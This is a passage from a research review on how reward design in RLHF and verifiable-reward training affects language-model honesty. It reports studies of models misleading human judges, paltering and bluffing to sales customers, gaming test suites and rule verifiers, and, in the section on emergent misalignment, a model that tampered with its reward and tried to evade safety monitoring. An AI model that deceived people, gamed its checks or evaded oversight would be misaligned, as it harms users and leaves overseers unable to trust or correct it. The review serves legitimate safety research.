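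Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and reran the original code. On QuALITY with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

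They traced this to the input. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that roughly 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. If a policy can't determine the answer and its judge can't check it, the policy can raise its reward only by arguing better. In the terms of the theory above, no part of this reward was grounded in the story.

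Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. This required a newer policy, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 can't read texts that long. They also made the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell during training, even though the original flaws were back. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that those flaws fully explain the reward hacking in the original simulation, since the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. The run also leaves open the main finding of Wen and colleagues, that people accepted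 more wrong answers while accuracy stayed the same, because this can happen without accuracy falling.

The re-examination is incomplete in other ways, most of which Chandna and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no human study and didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had no access to the stories either. They also made only small checks on programming, where they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

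No human study has measured how persuasive the corrected policy's remaining errors are. If people accepted 70.2% of them, as in the original experiment, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of questions, since wrong answers would make up 28% of the total. Before training, wrong answers made up 51% of the total and people accepted 46.7% of them, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 24% of questions. Users would therefore be slightly better off overall, but worse at spotting the errors that remained.

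The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. It argued that real raters have little time and can't check a long text, so a reward model without the text simulates them, and that human judges in earlier work had not seen the text either. It added that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that the experiment never instructed the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice. The earlier judges also had other help, such as an opposing debater and a tool that checked quotations.

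The reply reasonably justifies the simulated rater's limited information, since many raters do work without the facts. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model being trained, and hiding it removed the model's option of earning reward by being right. Even the simulated rater knew less than the real evaluators, who had the story in front of them.

The results still support the narrower claim that training against a judge without access to the evidence can produce arguments that also mislead people who have access to it, at least when the policy can't find the right answer. The 24-point figure is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. The programming result is better supported, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human preferences.

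### When training on preferences made models more truthful

RLHF improved accuracy in the corrected run and in other cases, such as InstructGPT's answers from supplied texts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF and much better afterwards. It also shows that the model's answer probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. The same training process can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while making its confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are correct.

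In the corrected run, the reward model was trained only on people's preferences between chatbot answers, yet it raised accuracy by 23 points once its input included the story. Preference data evidently taught it to use evidence it was given, which is consistent with the audits of reward models.

### A shop assistant trained on satisfaction

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy access to facts that the judge lacks. The policy works as an assistant in a simulated shop, where each customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight other features. The assistant can read the full table of features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer and judges which of two conversations was more satisfying, before finding out whether the purchase was any good.

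The true reward is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when a suitable product cost $300 gives 0.75. During training on immediate satisfaction, customers' ratings rose steadily while the true reward fell below zero.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what these policies had learned to say. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and changed only what the assistant's table recorded about the feature the customer wanted: present, absent or unspecified. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. For the version built on Llama 3 8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

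| What the assistant's table recorded | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, connects this result to the odds formula. A customer who can't see the table rewards good news whether or not it is true, so training raised the odds of the claim in all three cases. The increase was smallest where the claim was true. With the three cases weighted equally, the assistant described the feature correctly 71% of the time before training and 44% after.

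The policy could have lost track of the facts, or kept track and stopped reporting them. To separate these, Liang and colleagues asked it the same questions in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its first token as its belief, p. They compared p with its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using what they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

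The index is near 0 for an honest model and also for a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. It is near 1 when claims have little to do with beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them. This supports DeVilling's description of a polite liar, though only under a reward that could not detect the difference.

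Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also became much more common after RLHF. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Each instance was associated with a larger loss in the value of the customer's purchase, 0.89 after RLHF compared with 0.49 before. A reward based only on whether each sentence is true would not penalize paltering.

Several features of the design limit these findings. A language model supplied all the preferences, and the policies were small and trained only on sales conversations. Another language model supplied the labels for paltering and similar faults, and in a human check, the volunteers agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The effects were also smaller on a test covering 100 other assistant roles, where the four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted each rose by about 8 to 10%,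 compared with 27 to 58% in the shop.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Models can also please a judge by agreeing with a mistaken user, but researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence is observational. Researchers find that models agree with users more after RLHF than before, but this doesn't show whether the reward model, the optimisation or both together caused the increase.

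*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from the usual measurement, which counts how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. That count depends on both how far the objection moves the model and how confident the model was initially. Suppose an objection always divides the odds of the right answer by 8. A model that starts at 4 to 1 drops to 1 to 2 and switches, while one that starts at 19 to 1 drops to about 2.4 to 1 and keeps its answer. The second model looks less sycophantic, even though the objection reduced both models' odds by the same factor.

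According to the same study, post-training changes firmness far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim. Earlier counts alone therefore can't show that RLHF taught a model to defer. These include a comparison of 17 models, cited in the study, in which alignment training increased sycophancy and training for reasoning reduced it. A wrong answer is equally wrong for the user whether the model was too deferential or too unsure.

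*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proposes a correction: train for the same reward, but prevent agreement from rising above its level before post-training. The corrected policy is the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among those that meet this condition. If RLHF had raised the share of agreeing answers to some question from 40% to 70%, the correction would return it to 40% without changing the relative odds of answers within the agreeing group or within the non-agreeing group. This requires no relabelling of data. But users are often right, so a cap applied regardless would block good changes along with bad ones. Deciding where to apply it takes some knowledge of which users are mistaken.

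### Feedback after the consequences are known

The main response to all these failures is to give the judge more information. In *RLHS*, the simulated customer buys a product, finds out what it is really like, and only then gives feedback.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant claims to have checked that a model has it when it does not. If the customer is 90% convinced, they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. The lie therefore scores 0.8 higher than honesty if the customer gives feedback immediately, but 1 lower if they give it after delivery, when they can see that the purchase was worth −1.

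The outcome can come from a simulation, even an imperfect one. The simulation doesn't take the conversation as input, so the assistant can't influence it by sounding convincing. If the simulation wrongly delivered an 8K television 20% of the time, the average reward for the lie would still be −0.6. If it were wrong more than half the time, the average reward would be positive again.

Liang and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 200 people, who shopped with an assistant trained by DPO on one kind of feedback or the other:

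| Average result | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Real customers were at first about equally satisfied with the two assistants, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have missed the difference between them. No real customers used the untrained model, so the evidence that RLHF made matters worse comes only from simulated customers.

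Some of the improvement in honesty carried over to other subjects. On the TrustLLM benchmark's hallucination tests, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on outcomes. Sycophancy scores, where lower is better, changed less (0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, in the same order).

The method works only when an error has consequences that reveal it. Someone who wanted 8K will be disappointed by a television without it, but someone who reads a wrong poverty rate may never notice. In the human study, people who didn't buy a product learned nothing more, so this feedback would not catch an assistant that talked customers out of a good product. Liang and colleagues say that decisions with long chains of effects will need more elaborate simulations.

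### Debate

Debate might reveal the truth when no consequence will do so in time. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and judges who couldn't read the stories. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Judges that were language models improved from 48% to 76%. Michael and colleagues (2023), using human debaters, found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser who was wrong half the time.

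*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) reported the corresponding failure. Some of the later success may also come from the quotation checker, which proved to the judge that certain words were in the story, so part of the verdict rested on the text itself. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate helps language-model judges when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, but that results are mixed on tasks where everyone has the same information. In mathematics, for example, debate may help little if the judge can't follow the arguments.

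These experiments mostly measure whether debate helps a judge, not what happens when a model is trained to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train debaters against copies of themselves on reading comprehension, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single adviser to persuade judges did not improve their accuracy, which fits the result on QuALITY when a single model learned to argue before a judge who did not have the story.

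### Training for answers that are easy to check

A developer can also reward the policy for making the judge's work easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder for people to check in limited time.

Their alternative is a game with three roles. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round, the verifier trains on the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

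The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the procedure produces a skilled deceiver as well as a clear explainer, and a developer has to know which one is answering. The method can make correct solutions easier for people to recognise, but the verifier and the provers' rewards both depend on an answer key, so training needs something other than human judgement to establish which solutions are correct.

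## Training experiments with automatically checked answers

A program that checks answers applies the same rule every time, and a confident tone doesn't change its result. What a model can learn about truth from this kind of reward depends on what passing the check shows, which differs between answer keys, tests and proof checkers.

### What each check certifies

An answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, and a reward based on the key would reinforce the invalid method along with the answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and, when judging other proofs, often accept ones with obvious flaws.

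The software that compares answers with a key mostly errs by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers.

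Tests check a program's behavior only on the inputs tried. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a verifier that runs only the visible tests, or takes printed output as evidence of success, can reward code that doesn't do the intended job. Test suites therefore tend to err by accepting incorrect programs.

A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. Suppose someone translates a question about prime numbers into formal language and accidentally includes two assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker will accept a proof that doesn't answer the original question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found vacuous statements of this kind, as well as statements that nobody could prove. They also cite a system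 that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### What training on checked answers gained

Shao and colleagues report that within about a year, rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor to near-perfect scores in mathematics competitions with short numerical answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The low starting score suggests that the model also had to learn to present its answers in the required form, so the rise probably overstates how much mathematics it learned.

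Proofs have no final number to check, so Shao and colleagues trained a second language model to grade them. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But the grader could still earn reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model to check whether the listed flaws existed, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the grader's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but this was measured by the same third model that supplied part of the reward.

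The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. A worthless proof earned up to 0.24 if the model identified the flaws and nothing if it rated the proof perfect. Without such training, the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors. However, the mark is not a proper scoring rule. If a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless, predicting a perfect score gives a higher average mark than any lower prediction.

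The finished model used a large search over candidate proofs to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own attempts. Rewarding only final answers had not taught this skill.

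### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) suggested that some of these gains may have little to do with checking the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. When rewards are random, each answer has an expected advantage of zero, so a simple analysis predicts no improvement.

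The result didn't generalise well. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The original study attributes the gain to the cap that GRPO puts on each update, which makes the updates slightly uneven and so amplifies a habit the model already had, here reasoning in the style of program code. Another study attributes the gain to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third study calculates that the effect of the cap is too small to matter, finds gains in other model families too, and attributes them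 to the strength of the starting model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards combined with the cap mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. It adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, the dataset MATH-500 comes from.

The question in the prompt may also contribute to the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on questions made of random tokens and rewarded its answers at random. In one condition, an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, and in the other, the tokens stood alone. Accuracy after training differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared with Qwen and Llama models. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that some of the random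 updates happen to reinforce.

Whichever explanation is right, random rewards can't have taught the models any mathematical facts, because a random reward doesn't depend on the right answer. They can only have made existing knowledge easier to use. A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the verifier taught the model anything, unless the experiment also includes a run with random rewards and a test that is newer than the model.

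### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

A verifier that makes mistakes at random still gives right answers a higher average reward, as long as it isn't too unreliable. Write FP for the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN for the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − FP − FN

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7. In the odds formula, the optimal policy's odds of a right answer would then grow by a factor of exp(0.7/β) instead of exp(1/β). At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones.

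Several experiments that Gupta and Joshi review roughly match this. When researchers reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50% it learned nothing. Other results show limits to this tolerance:

- Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.
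- Reversing 10% of individual rewards within groups did more damage than reversing up to 15% of whole groups.
- With J fixed at 0.3, a programming model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. It scored 20.8 without errors.

A verifier's random errors give a policy no pattern to learn, but if its false positives depend on some feature of the answer, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular trigger word. The share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, a polite opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the starting model already produced it.

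Language models used as verifiers have such triggers even when no one plants them. In one study, by the end of training against a language-model judge, 94% of the outputs consisted of a stock opening phrase. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Answer keys can also contain errors that the model already tends to make. When researchers replaced entries in a key with the model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of entries replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced. The known methods of correcting for random noise didn't help, and only rechecking the labels did. A popular misconception in an answer key would be this kind of error, since a model trained on human text is likely to share it.

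Ordinary test suites fall somewhere between random noise and planted triggers, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) measured the effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained small programming models for 400 steps on 250 Python exercises. The reward came from either the exercises' original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored the models from both versions on new exercises, using the larger kind of suite.

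The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but models trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new exercises than models trained with the larger suites, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The comparison even favoured the larger suites, because the final scoring used the same kind of test. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest were acceptable programs that the larger suite had rejected for some other reason.

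These false positives didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The models also had no single trick to learn, since the 55 wrong programs in the largest category were all different. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model or a longer run might still find a pattern.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier only tests whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the question, so a model can pass any question by listing the eastbound trains by name.

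To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and test the same answer again, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still passes. Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave answers that passed the original test but failed the renamed one on 4, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so on 368. For GPT-5 mini, the count rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as reasoning increased from low to medium to high. Models not trained with RLVR, such as GPT-4o, never gave such answers.

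The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so Helff and colleagues had to assume which of its models used RLVR. Two of the three open OLMo models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut either, although a version trained for longer did on 13 tasks. Stronger evidence comes from two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the score on renamed trains began to differ after about 250 steps, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. There was almost no gap when the reward came from the renamed trains.

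### True statements that don't answer the question

Every line in such a list is true; train 0, for example, does go east. The model has passed a check of its facts without finding the rule, so rewarding factual accuracy alone would not have prevented the shortcut.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for explanations. In its experiments, a set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to state the decision and cite the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision. This gives every answer a true score during training, whichever reward the model is trained on.

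The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that really mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the model cited:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three features explain a decision and the model cites those three plus five others, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its score is about 0.55. A common simplified check would give the same answer full marks because it tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision.

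Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score raised that score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87 on rules the model hadn't seen. Training on the simplified check lowered the exact score to 0.67, although the model scored 0.94 on the check. The model had learned to cite about eight features. Training on a check that measured only recall also led to padding.

When the reward depended only on the decision, the model soon decided correctly every time. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its explanations scored 0.71 at the end, slightly worse than at the start. Using a language model as a judge did no harm in this experiment, because the judge's mistakes rarely changed which explanation ranked higher.

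The simplified check caused harm in all ten repeat runs, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. Its size varied, and the researchers couldn't establish why. The task is also unusually well defined, since few explanations in ordinary language have a complete list of possible causes that a program could check them against.

### Why a rising reward can hide falling accuracy

A developer normally has no exact score to compare with the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out what this implies when the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a fraction *a* of all answers, and a fraction *q* of those are wrong, the fraction of right answers is *a*(1 − *q*). If training raises *a* from 60% to 70% while *q* rises from 10% to 25%, the reward goes up but the share of right answers falls from 54% to 52.5%.

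The odds formula might seem to rule this out, since right answers and accepted errors earn the same reward. But that formula describes the optimum with a KL penalty, whereas Moya and colleagues study the path that training takes through the network's parameters without a penalty, and on that path the odds can change. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of right answers, which gives the direction of parameter change that makes them more probable. Let h and n be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. The log-odds of an accepted error against a right answer then change at the rate

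a(1 − a) · [ (h − g)·(g − n) + q |h − g|² ]

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with q, so accepted errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive when the features that distinguish right answers from rejected ones are even more pronounced in accepted errors. For example, right answers might be tidily formatted more often than rejected ones, and accepted errors might always be tidy. Learning to be tidy would then favour the errors. The first term can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second, the errors become rarer.

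Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record can't reveal the problem. They consider two cases with the same verifier and questions, where some accepted answers are wrong in only one case. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution. No monitor based on this record can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based on it can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers.

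The remedy is information from outside the record, such as audits in which a reliable judge labels some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues designed a correction that uses these labels to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. In their experiment with a language model, correctness was falling while the verifier's reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline.

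Renaming the trains, running a hundred extra tests and computing the exact reasons for a decision all supply this kind of outside information. Some of it is available before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted the false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The rank correlation between this count and the reward later given to false positives was 0.80. The count predicts which tasks will reward wrong programs, but not how much worse the trained model will perform.

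### Refuting a claim and confirming it

Tests can refute some claims, such as the claim that a program is correct, but can never confirm them. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this asymmetry affects training.

In one experiment, a model judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program on that input. A valid counterexample earns r and an invalid one earns 0. The answer "correct" earns b without any check, because in practice the reward can't distinguish a correct program from one whose bugs the tests miss. For a buggy program, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt at a counterexample earns r with probability p, the model's rate of finding valid ones.

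Suppose the policy answers n times about one buggy program, with k bluffs and n − k honest attempts. The average reward is (k·b + (n − k)·pr)/n, so the expected advantages, meaning each reward minus this average, are

bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

attempt: k/n · (pr − b)

Training makes a bluff more likely whenever its reward, b, is greater than pr, where p is the probability that an attempted counterexample is valid and r is the reward for a valid one. Suppose p = 0.7 and the model gives eight answers, two of them bluffs. If the reward is 1 for either verdict, a bluff has an advantage of +0.225 and an attempt has an average advantage of −0.075. If the reward for a valid counterexample is raised to 2, these values become −0.3 and +0.1. Equal rewards for both verdicts teach a model to bluff unless its counterexamples are always valid.

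This predicts that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction with small models on three tasks. The first was the programming task. The second was simple logic puzzles in Datalog, a language of facts and rules, where they deliberately rewarded unproved claims that a conclusion follows. The third was school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know", which was also a fixed amount given without a check. They counted a run as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant questions at the end, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or fewer. Some starting models for the logic puzzles had extra training that raised p.

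| Task and starting model | p | Nearest pr/b at which all runs collapsed | Nearest pr/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-step, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-step, extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
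| School mathematics, "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided it, because p can rise during training. At a starting ratio of 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, all four runs first bluffed more and then recovered to 68–85% honesty. By then the model's success rate p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the current ratio above 1. The race in the title refers to the model's need to improve its honest attempts before bluffs replace them.

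To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. The lottery provided no incentive for the model to improve its attempts. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two ended between collapse and survival.

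Correct programs complicate the picture. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs as well. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this pull and p now gives most weight to the questions on which the model still wavers between verdicts. The pull fades as the model settles its answers on correct programs. On the programming task, 1 + κ corresponded to a ratio of about 2.1 at the start. Runs at 1.25 fell almost to zero honesty and were still climbing when training ended.

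Raising r further doesn't solve the problem, because the reward for finding bugs then leads models to call correct programs buggy too. At a ratio of 2, the two programming models recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs as correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%. The one model trained without correct programs was calling every correct program buggy within 30 steps.

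Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for checked attempts and reducing it once p has risen. On the three-step puzzles, models trained this way were 78–82% honest at the end of training, compared with 20–47% for models trained with the lower reward from the start.

They also tested ten models that had collapsed on the two-step puzzles, using a probe fitted before training. The probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts the right verdict from a model's internal activity. After the collapse, it still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92–99% of the time when given one of each. But with its original cut-off, it now gave the same verdict as the model on most of the puzzles where the model bluffed. The models still represented the difference between true and false conclusions, but training had shifted both the internal signal and the answers towards the rewarded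 verdict. Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their shop assistant, which still represented the facts but had stopped reporting them.

These experiments trained models with at most 3.8 billion parameters for up to 200 steps, and most of the thresholds rest on one or two runs. Standard GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which would have lowered the threshold on the two-step puzzles to about 0.77.

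The asymmetry probably extends to factual questions. A model can support the claim that some study found a link between two things by citing the study, but if it claims that no such study exists, a search can only fail to find a counterexample. Rewarding "no evidence" whenever the search finds nothing would create the same incentive to bluff. Where both verdicts can be proved, an easy solution is to reward only valid proofs. Models rewarded this way on the logic puzzles stayed at least 90% honest throughout.

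### What learned cheating spreads to

A policy that learns to cheat one verifier may have learned only a fact about that verifier, or it may have learned to cheat more generally. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the second outcome in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that discovered reward hacks during reinforcement learning on programming tasks later behaved badly in unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models on the bad behaviour itself.

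Outsiders couldn't tell how general the result was because they had no access to Anthropic's models or training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models and released the code, data and trained models.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the link between hacking and misalignment. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about as well on the alignment tests as models that had never hacked.

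The same experimenters also tried to get this protection by first training a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but this did not prevent the misalignment. A model's statements about its conduct can evidently change without changing how that conduct generalises.

Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a much larger model, the size of its Opus models, and 80 of the company's training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. They say it will take many kinds of harmful action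 to get the reward for its current task. The experiment shows what a high rate of reward hacking can cause, but because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, it doesn't show how often normal training causes it.

The leaky Python tests would predict this behaviour poorly. Zhang points out that the wrong programs that passed them read as honest attempts, so rewarding them may not teach a model that it is cheating. The prompt results in *Shallow Beliefs* fit that explanation, since the same hacks did less harm when the instructions allowed them. Two verifiers with equal false positive rates could therefore have very different effects on a model's honesty elsewhere, depending on whether the wrong answers they accept are ordinary mistakes or deliberate tricks.

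## Training experiments with rewards for factuality and admitted uncertainty

There is no answer key for a biography or an account of why poverty fell, so a developer who wants such writing to be truthful has to construct a reward for it. Other developers keep to short questions and change the reward for declining to answer or for stating how sure the model is. Any of these rewards can lower the share of false statements, but the model may have learned more facts, dropped claims it would have got wrong, or just said less. To see which has happened, we have to count right, wrong and missing answers separately.

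### Scoring prose claim by claim

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write accurate long answers. Their reward uses an existing evaluation method called VeriScore, which works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that someone could check one at a time.
2. A program searches the web for each claim.
3. A language model reads the search results and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
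4. The program counts the supported claims, F, and all the claims, T.

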